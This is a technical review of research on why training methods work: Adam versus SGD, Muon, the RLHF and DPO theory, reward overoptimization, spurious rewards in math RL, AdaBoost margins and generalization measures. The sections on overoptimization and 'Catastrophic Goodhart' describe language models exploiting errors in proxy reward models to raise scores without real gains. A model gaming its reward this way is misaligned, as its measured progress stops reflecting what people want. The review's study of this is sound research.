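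This account fits what Kunstner and colleagues saw in 2023, but Srećković and colleagues proposed it after seeing the pattern, and the theorem covers sign descent, not Adam. The rare-word and block explanations apply more narrowly than first proposed. Each describes a condition that can slow SGD down, but the condition produces a large gap only when SGD has too few steps to overcome it.

*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) extends the comparison to images, genomics and graphs, and reports that the advantage moves from SGD to Adam as batches grow. This shift depends on the combination of data and network. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) finds that SGD matches or beats AdamW when language models are trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This agrees with the earlier finding that differences between blocks shrink after a model's main training,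 although reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary training in other ways.

### Explaining Muon

Researchers are now trying to explain Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices that appeared in 2024 and often outperforms Adam on language models. Any matrix splits into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon takes the running average of the gradient, keeps its directions and sets all their strengths to about 1. For a matrix with 5 and −0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the result has 1 and −1 on the diagonal, the same as in sign descent. Developers usually still use Adam for some layers, including the one that represents words.

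Several explanations of Muon reuse ideas about Adam. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) argues that Muon is better at learning rare associations, much as Adam is better than SGD at learning rare words. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) compares how SGD, Adam and Muon divide a step among a matrix's directions. SGD puts most of the step into a few strong directions, while Muon treats all directions equally. Adam falls in between. It raised the relative strength of the weaker directions about tenfold compared with SGD, but the strong ones still dominated. The paper also uses this account to design new variants of Muon, which gives the account a test it could fail.

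*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) explains Muon's advantage in terms of curvature. It proves that, in a simplified model, the loss curves less on average along Muon's steps than along gradient descent's. Researchers had earlier explained Adam's advantage in a similar way. Srećković and colleagues checked that explanation and found low curvature along the steps whenever training went well, with SGD as well as Adam, so low curvature may be a sign of successful training rather than its cause.

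*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) instead attributes Muon's advantage to the interaction between layers. Its experiments alternated between training an earlier layer and a later one. SGD often reduced the loss faster while only the earlier layer was changing, but Muon pulled ahead once the later layer had adapted, because the earlier layer now gave the later one more useful signals. This is hard to reconcile with any explanation in which each Muon step is better by itself. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (October 2026) returns to the role of gradient noise.

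Varying the batch size is an obvious way to test all these explanations. When Marek and colleagues trained a model with 30 million weights on single-sequence batches, SGD, Adam and Muon reached similar losses, and the differences grew with the batch size. Muon's advantage nearly disappears when the batches are small, which an explanation based only on the data or the network would have to account for.

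## Does reinforcement learning from human feedback work for the reasons its theory gives?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people are likely to prefer. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. RLHF has an unusually neat theory, built around a short formula for the model that perfect training would produce. The formula is correct, but real training departs from it in several ways.

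### The method and its dates

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure in three stages:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers. This gives the reference model.
2. The reference model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, its reward.
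3. A copy of the reference model writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes those with high rewards more likely. A KL penalty charges the copy for moving its output probabilities away from those of the reference model.

RLHF was in use before its theoretical explanation, although the mathematics in that explanation was already familiar to researchers who study control problems. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) trace the KL-penalized objective to Jaques and colleagues in 2017 and the full method to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. By 2022 other teams had used the method for summaries and general assistants, yet Korbak and colleagues wrote that the motivation for the penalty was "not widely understood".

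### The objective and its solution

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r is the reward. Only the difference in reward matters. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

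Now write π(y) for the probability that the language model gives answer y to some prompt, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. The last stage of RLHF tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

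Finding the best π takes only a few lines. The two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so divide each by their total, Z, to get a proper set of probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*), where KL(π, π*) is the divergence of π from π*. Since Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The ideal model's probability for each answer is therefore the reference probability times exp(r/β), renormalized.

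Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and B has the higher reward:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 2 |
| After multiplying, β = 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Ideal probability, β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| After multiplying, β = 0.5 | 0.90 | 5.46 |
| Ideal probability, β = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

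A smaller β makes the reward count for more. As β approaches zero, the ideal model gives answer B every time.

This algebra is confirmed, since it is a theorem and nobody has found a fault in it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces the proof and calls it a known result. But the theorem applies to a perfectly trained model. It doesn't show whether training produces such a model, or whether the rewards match what people want.

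### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues pointed out that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the ideal model is the posterior. RLHF is then approximate Bayesian inference, and Gal and Ghahramani had earlier argued the same of dropout.

Korbak and colleagues used this to explain why the penalty matters. Without the penalty, the best possible model gives only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward function is perfect. They call this distribution collapse, and they cite many experiments in which training on reward alone made text repetitive and less fluent. With the penalty, the best possible model keeps some of the reference model's variety.

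They also argued that RLHF's success comes from minimizing a divergence, "not the reward maximisation aspect". The algebra alone does not establish this. Their argument was that reinforcement learning without the penalty degrades the text, while a related method that minimizes a divergence without reinforcement learning works well.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their account did not yet explain why the average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula does give this result in a simple case. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Multiplying each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and renormalizing moves the whole curve up by s²/β and gives a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). The average reward therefore rises by s√(2 KL).

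### Removing the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms gives each answer's reward in terms of the ideal model:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is very hard to compute, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The probability that people prefer A to B becomes

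P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

m = β log[π*(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π*(B)/π_ref(B)]

In the example with β = 1, ideal training multiplies B's probability by 4.51 and A's by 0.61. The logarithms of these factors are 1.51 and −0.49, which differ by 2, the difference in reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the ideal model, π*, with the model in training and adjusts that model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In tests with models of up to 6 billion weights, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and producing dialogue. Reinterpreting RLHF thus produced a simpler method that worked, which is more than most post hoc theories achieve, but these results do not show that either method reaches the ideal model.

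### Do trained models rank answers as the theory requires?

The formula implies how a perfectly trained model should rank a pair of answers. If a share α of people prefer answer A to B, then

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, but the reference model makes A 100 times less likely than B. With β = 1, people's preference multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by only 4, so even the ideal model ranks B first. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by about a million, which makes A about 10,000 times as likely as B.

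Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, compared real models with this ideal. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, gave the preferred answer a higher probability in only 40% of pairs, while the ideal figure was typically 99%. Length explains part of the shortfall, because people often prefer longer answers, which have lower probabilities. Adjusting for length raised the model's accuracy to 53%, against an ideal of 97%. Across the four models they compared with the ideal, including two trained with DPO, the shortfall ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

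Chen and colleagues traced DPO's shortfall to the reference model. They proved that even a mild ranking error in that model can be almost impossible for DPO to correct, and they found that training rarely reversed a ranking.

They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and a model can write better answers without correctly ranking someone else's. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the model's answers. Once the model had moved far from the reference, the two measures moved in opposite directions. These models therefore succeed for some reason other than reaching the distribution in the formula.

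### One reward for many people

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single reward per answer can account for everyone's choices. But people often disagree. Korbak and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time in one well-known RLHF project and 72% in another.

Disagreement among raters can produce preferences that no single reward fits. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) say that such cycles often arise from diverse raters and call the Bradley-Terry assumption unreasonable for pooled data, although they use it for most of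 their own analysis.

Pooling comparisons also hides how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of users value A 3 points more than B, and the other 40% value B 10 points more than A. If each user follows the Bradley-Terry model, A wins about 57% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. Yet B gives the higher average benefit, since 40% of 10 is 4 and 60% of 3 is 1.8. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from pooled comparisons without information about who made them.

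The model of human preference therefore has a narrower scope. It can describe people with similar tastes, but the score it produces may not represent what a varied group wants. As of 2026, it is still the standard way to fit a reward model.

### Too much optimization

A reward model is only an approximation, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this happens. Human ratings were too expensive, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

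As optimization went on, the gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to improve. Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. There the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to the data. They settled on this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This was a real advance prediction, though of a pattern and not of its cause. For reinforcement learning, log d takes the place of d inside the brackets.

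Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't explain the curve. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, optimizing the proxy would also select for high noise. If the noise and the gold score had equal variances, half of each gain in the proxy score would come from noise, but the other half would be a real gain in the gold score, so the gold score would never fall. Since it did fall, the proxy's errors must have some other structure.

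The experiments also bear on Korbak and colleagues' claim about the mechanism. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and the gold score still rose at first. Adding the penalty increased the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. They warned that this might depend on their settings. Their algorithm also limits how far the model moves at each step, and a gold score does not measure variety, Korbak and colleagues' main concern. The results narrow the claim, since staying near the reference model may well be important but the explicit penalty is not the only way to do it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an alignment paper that draws on the Bayesian reading, also notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence.

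DPO drops the reward model but still overoptimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of a gold score.

By 2026 theory had caught up with part of this pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat RLHF as picking good answers from a large pool, using noisy comparisons between some of them. Each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation s. They prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

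s √(2 min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of the pool that is relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two quantities, this is the square-root law. Beyond that point, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and they do so very slowly. For large M, multiplying the number of comparisons by ten justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

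Aouad and colleagues then tested the predicted dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. The assumption of independent rewards is unrealistic, since a reward model can learn from one answer about similar ones, but the fit suggests this matters less than one might expect. The bound levels off where Gao and colleagues saw the gold score drop, so it better explains why gains stop than why further training does harm.

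### When the penalty cannot help

Developers hope the KL penalty will limit the damage from errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof applies when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reference model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t², so a reward above one million has a probability of one in a trillion. A model that raises this probability to one in 100,000 adds at least about 10 to its average reward (1,000,000/100,000). Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.00015, because the two behave the same almost all the time. With rarer and more extreme answers, the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. If the extreme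 rewards come from errors, the model's answers may be no more useful than the reference model's.

When the errors have light tails, extreme rewards are too rare for this method to work. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are also independent of an answer's true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes the ideal model's answers as useful as one likes.

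Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for extreme cases found an answer that scored well above average, but it was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would require about 13 units of KL divergence, and doing so would add less than 0.03 to the average reward. The failure in the theorem therefore seems unlikely for those two models. But the favourable theorem cannot describe Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold score fell. Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of usefulness, which would be one reason the theorem doesn't apply. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works with imperfect rewards.

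### Accurate rewards can teach slowly

If RLHF works by passing on what the reward model has learned, a more accurate reward model should produce a better language model. Developers usually measure accuracy as the share of pairs of responses that the reward model ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that this measure can be misleading.

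The size of the gaps between rewards matters as well as the ranking. Rewards of 0 and 2 rank two answers the same way as rewards of 0 and 0.02, but in the earlier example with β = 1, the smaller gap would raise B's ideal probability from 0.1 to just 0.102. Razin and colleagues proved that small gaps also slow down training. If the answers a model is likely to give all have similar rewards, the gradient is nearly zero, and the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the rewards' variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower limit on the time tenfold.

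They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion weights, again using a large reward model in place of human judgments. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly but had little variance improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate ones did. Over the first pass through the prompts, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. For accuracy on the language model's own answers, the correlation was −0.28, though this is partly because they deliberately included an accurate reward model with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

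For the first couple of passes, training with some imperfect reward models worked better than training with the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under these proxies and could decline. Accuracy therefore affects how far training can safely go, and variance affects how fast it gets there. The best reward model also differed between language models, which a benchmark of accuracy alone cannot show.

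### Why does it help to generate new answers?

DPO usually trains offline, on a fixed set of answers. Standard RLHF trains online, with the model generating new answers for the reward model to score. Online training generally gives better results, which is puzzling because the reward model is trained only on the same human choices, so its scores on new answers add no information about what people want.

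Swamy and colleagues proved that the two approaches give the same result under ideal conditions, including perfect optimization and a reward model and language model that can represent the same set of reward functions. But when they compared the approaches on summarization, using the same starting model, human data and optimizer, online training performed better.

They considered five explanations and found evidence against most of them. One was that the extra answers make the optimization easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped. Another was that reward models make better use of varied data, but the advantage persisted when all the data came from a single model. Reward models did generalize better than language models used as judges, but the reason for this was still unexplained.

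Swamy and colleagues proposed that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judge from limited data, and reinforcement learning then needs to consider only models that do well by a simple judge. This implies that online training should lose its advantage if judging is as hard as writing. They tested two such cases:

- With summaries of only two words, writing is about as simple as judging. Online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
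- With a score that counts words shared with a human-written summary, the judge has to know that summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement.

Either result could have contradicted the explanation, so they confirm it for summarization with these models. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on long tasks that require planning, but they did not test such tasks.

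### Rewards that carry no information

The formula also implies that if a coin toss decides every reward, the ideal model is the reference model. All answers then have the same expected reward, so the formula multiplies every probability by the same number, and renormalizing cancels that factor.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that real training can behave very differently. They studied a relative of RLHF in which a program checks answers to mathematics problems, so there are no human raters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, where it had started at 49.4%:

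| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards improved Llama and OLMo models only a little, or made them worse. They also helped the Qwen model much less on the 2025 AIME, a competition written after the model's training data ended. On that test, correct rewards clearly helped more than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

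At first, Shao and colleagues suggested that training brings out a useful habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing computer code that it cannot run. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Prompting the model to use code also improved its score, so the habit seems to help. But if each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, using code every time would have raised the score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. More frequent use of code therefore accounts for at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

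The revised version by Shao and colleagues, from February 2026, explains how random rewards could strengthen a habit. The training algorithm stops pushing a word's probability up or down once it has changed by a set fraction, say 20%, a rule called clipping. A word with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20% without exceeding 1, so clipping limits only its decreases. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely words more likely.

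Other researchers dispute this. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, gives the main evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 when shown 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this memorization inside Qwen models, but it counts any question the model gets right only after training as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to show.

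Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that in most of the seven popular papers they checked, including the one by Shao and colleagues, the starting models scored well below their official results. So much of the apparent gain might come from learning the expected answer format, which better prompts could achieve without training. The 13.8 points for merely putting answers in a box are consistent with this.

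These objections have not settled the matter, and as of October 2026 *Checking the Checkers* still describes the question as open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were not in Qwen's training data, and that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. According to *Checking the Checkers*, other work finds the clipping effect too small to matter and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. In OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. The instruction may bring out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforce.

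These experiments show that an improved score is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. They used no human preferences, so they do not show that RLHF would work with random rewards. The usual explanation for why RLHF helps is that the reward steers the model towards better answers. That fits the early part of training in the gold-model experiments, where true reward could be measured, but a given improvement may also come from behaviours the model already had.

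## How have well-known explanations of other methods fared?

Batch normalization, dropout, Adam and RLHF are a small sample. Researchers have also argued for years about why AdaBoost works, why very large networks do well on new data, and why contrastive learning, which trains networks without labels, produces useful features.

### AdaBoost and its margins

AdaBoost combines many weak classifiers, usually decision trees, into a strong one by a weighted vote. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced it in the mid-1990s. It grows the trees one after another and gives every training example a weight. If a tree's weighted error is ε, its vote counts for

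α = ½ ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

A tree with an error of 10% gets a vote of 1.10, and a tree with an error of 40% gets 0.20. AdaBoost then raises the weights of the examples the tree misclassified until they make up half of the total weight, so those examples have more influence on the next tree.

Boosting worked very well, but it was puzzling that the test error could keep falling after the training error had reached zero. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) reports a test error of 13.8% for a single tree on a dataset of letters. After five trees, the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4%. After 1,000 trees, the test error was 3.1%, even though the last 995 trees could not improve the fit to the training labels and made the classifier far more complicated. Freund and Schapire's earlier theory allowed a gap between training and test error of about √(Td/m), where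 T is the number of trees, d measures the complexity of a single tree and m is the number of examples. That gap grows with T, so the theory predicted that adding trees would eventually do harm.

Schapire and colleagues' new explanation was that AdaBoost keeps making its correct answers more confident. With labels y and votes h(x) that are either 1 or −1, the margin of an example is

margin = y Σ αₜhₜ(x) / Σ αₜ

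If trees with 80% of the voting weight are right about an example, its margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After five trees, 7.7% of the letters had a margin below 0.5. After 100 trees, none did. The authors also proved that, with high probability and leaving out logarithmic factors, for any threshold θ,

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin ≤ θ + √(d/(mθ²))

The number of trees no longer appears in the bound from Schapire and colleagues. Doubling the margins tightens the bound as much as quadrupling the data. Schapire and colleagues admitted that it was too loose to predict actual error rates and offered it as a qualitative explanation.

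### Breiman's attack

If large margins explain AdaBoost's success, an algorithm that produces larger margins should do better. The statistician Leo Breiman built such an algorithm, arc-gv, which maximizes the smallest margin in the training set. It produced larger margins than AdaBoost but usually had a higher test error. In *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999), he concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete". He also proved a bound based on the smallest margin that was tighter than Schapire and colleagues' bound, which made arc-gv's poor results even harder to reconcile with the margin explanation.

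Seven years later, Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 trees and found the same pattern. They also measured the depth of each tree, which is the largest number of questions on any path from the root to a leaf. Breiman had given every tree 16 leaves but had not controlled depth, which can differ between trees with the same number of leaves.

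| Dataset | Test error (%), AdaBoost / arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| DNA splicing | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

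Arc-gv grew deeper trees than AdaBoost on all five datasets. Deeper trees are more specialized, and arc-gv's individual trees did show a larger gap between training and test error. Since the bound depends on the complexity of the individual trees as well as the margin, arc-gv's results no longer contradict it. This defence of the bound is weakest for the digits 1 and 7, where the depths were almost equal and arc-gv's error was still nearly twice AdaBoost's.

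Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, which are trees with a single split and so all have the same complexity. AdaBoost did better than arc-gv on four of the five datasets. But it also had the higher average margin on all five, because arc-gv had raised the smallest margins at the expense of the rest. The experiment therefore didn't test the theory, which would have required one algorithm to have higher margins throughout at equal complexity. Reyzin and Schapire left open whether any type of tree would allow such a test.

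Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*, kept the trees that AdaBoost had grown and recalculated only the voting weights, so that every margin rose or stayed the same. They did this for 20 datasets with 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 four-leaf trees. In the 80 comparisons, the new weights lowered the test error 12 times, raised it 10 times and left it unchanged 58 times, though in some of these cases there was little or no room to raise the margins. With 1,000 trees, the new weights did better on six datasets and worse on one.

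Many of the test sets were too small to reveal a modest benefit. In one example that favoured the margin theory, the error fell from 6.60% to 5.66%, a difference of one case in a test set of about 106. Still, if margins were the main cause of AdaBoost's low error, raising all of them with the same trees should have reduced the error more consistently.

### Repairs and rivals

Theorists responded to Breiman with better bounds. In *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, Gao and Zhou (2010) proved a bound that uses the same quantities as Schapire and colleagues' bound but is tighter than Breiman's. Their bound depends on the whole distribution of margins, so a large minimum margin does not guarantee a good bound.

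The repaired theory then fitted newer boosting programs poorly. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a popular successor, on forest cover data. LightGBM had much smaller margins and deeper trees. Under the theory, both should have raised its test error, but its error was slightly lower than AdaBoost's. They traced the small margins to trees that output almost zero for most examples. Suppose the first tree correctly votes 1 for an example and the next 99 trees, with equal weights, all output 0. The margin drops from 1 to 0.01, although the answer is no less reliable.

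Grønlund and colleagues proved a new bound that takes the size of the trees' outputs into account, and it ranked the two programs much more accurately. They designed the bound after seeing the old one fail, so its success on the same data is weak evidence. Its agreement with results on further datasets is stronger evidence.

One popular rival explanation reinterprets AdaBoost as a step-by-step way to minimize an exponential loss, and it led to the gradient boosting methods that people use today. But Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, point to a variant that performed about as well on simulated data even though its exponential loss stayed constant.

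Wyner and colleagues conjecture that AdaBoost succeeds because it fits every training example exactly. When a tree fits the data very locally, a mislabelled example affects predictions only for nearby points, and averaging many trees shrinks the affected area further. Random forests, which average randomly grown trees, do the same without concentrating on hard examples. This account implies that people should boost large trees for many rounds, rather than use small trees and stop early, as the statistical theory implies. They cite experiments in which large trees usually did better.

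The guarantee itself is now in excellent shape. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, used margins to prove that AdaBoost's error in the worst case is, up to a constant factor,

d ln(nγ²/d)/(nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n

where n is the number of examples, γ is how far each tree beats coin-flipping, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The idea for the proof came out of exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5. *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023) had already shown that AdaBoost wastes some of its data in the worst case, and other boosting algorithms avoid the first logarithm. With 100,000 examples, γ = 0.1 and d = 10, that logarithm is about 4.6.

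The theorems about margins hold up, but margins explain less of boosting's success than first claimed. They help explain why adding more trees need not cause overfitting, but they do not reliably predict which of two boosted classifiers will do better.

### Networks that memorize random labels

Neural networks pose the same puzzle on a larger scale. The classical explanation of why a model does well on new data is that it comes from a limited class. If the class is too simple to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be an accident. In one standard form, the gap between training and test error is small when the class's Rademacher complexity is small:

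R = average over random signs σ of max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)

Here h ranges over all the functions in the class. R measures how well the class can fit coin tosses, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this in the most direct way. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's small images with random ones and trained standard networks on them without changing any settings. Ben Recht, who shared the award that set off the alchemy dispute, was one of the authors. An Inception network with about 1.6 million weights gave these results:

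| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

An accuracy of 9.78% is about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels. Networks could also memorize labels for images of pure noise.

Since the networks fit random labels perfectly, their Rademacher complexity is close to 1, and the bound based on it allows any test error. Zhang and colleagues ruled out the VC dimension, another measure of a class's capacity, for similar reasons. They also ruled out uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example changes. Uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the network that does well on test data from the one that performs at chance.

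Regularization, such as weight decay or dropout, does not restrict the class enough in practice to support the explanation. The 85.75% in the table came from a network without weight decay or altered copies of the images, and adding both raised it only to 89.05%. On ImageNet, a network with regularization still memorized most of the random labels. SGD is not limited to a simple part of the class either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the functions that training can reach were all simple, random labels would have produced a high training error.

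The classical explanation is refuted for these networks, although its theorems remain true. A less restrictive idea survived, that training tends to produce complicated functions only when simple ones don't fit the data. Zhang and colleagues noted that in linear models SGD converges to a solution with small weights. Researchers then had to find a quantity, measured on the trained network, that is low when the network will do well on new data.

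### Testing the measures in bulk

Theorists proposed dozens of such quantities, but most papers tested theirs on only a few networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested about 40 of them on more than 10,000 networks. The main analysis covered 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate. All of them reached about the same low training loss, so differences in how well they fit the training data could not explain the results.

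For each pair of networks, Jiang and colleagues checked whether the one with the higher measure also had the larger gap between training and test accuracy. They summarized the results with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair correctly, 0 if it is no better than chance and −1 if it ranks every pair backwards. Some of the overall scores were:

| Measure | τ |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.484 |
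| Path norm, from the products of weights along each path | 0.373 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 |
| Bound based on how far each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 |

The last of these comes from a well-known theorem, but it ranked about three-quarters of the pairs backwards, partly because the bound grows with depth and the deeper networks in this experiment did better on new data. The theorem still holds, because it gives only an upper limit on the error, and that limit is so high that it can rise while the error falls. Jiang and colleagues note that almost all existing bounds have this weakness on current networks.

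The best measure ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. It did well when networks differed in depth (0.824) or learning rate (0.762) but poorly when they differed in dropout (0.148). Jiang and colleagues also warned that a measure can score well for the wrong reason. One that tracks depth perfectly but is otherwise random would get a τ of 0.362, about the same as the path norm. To expose such cases, they also averaged the scores within each setting, which lowered the artificial measure's score to 0.11.

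Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging altogether, because a good average conceals where an explanation fails, such as when it works for changes in depth but not for changes in width. They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments and scored each one by the kind of change it predicted worst. By that score, none did better than a coin toss, because each was wrong every time for at least one kind of change.

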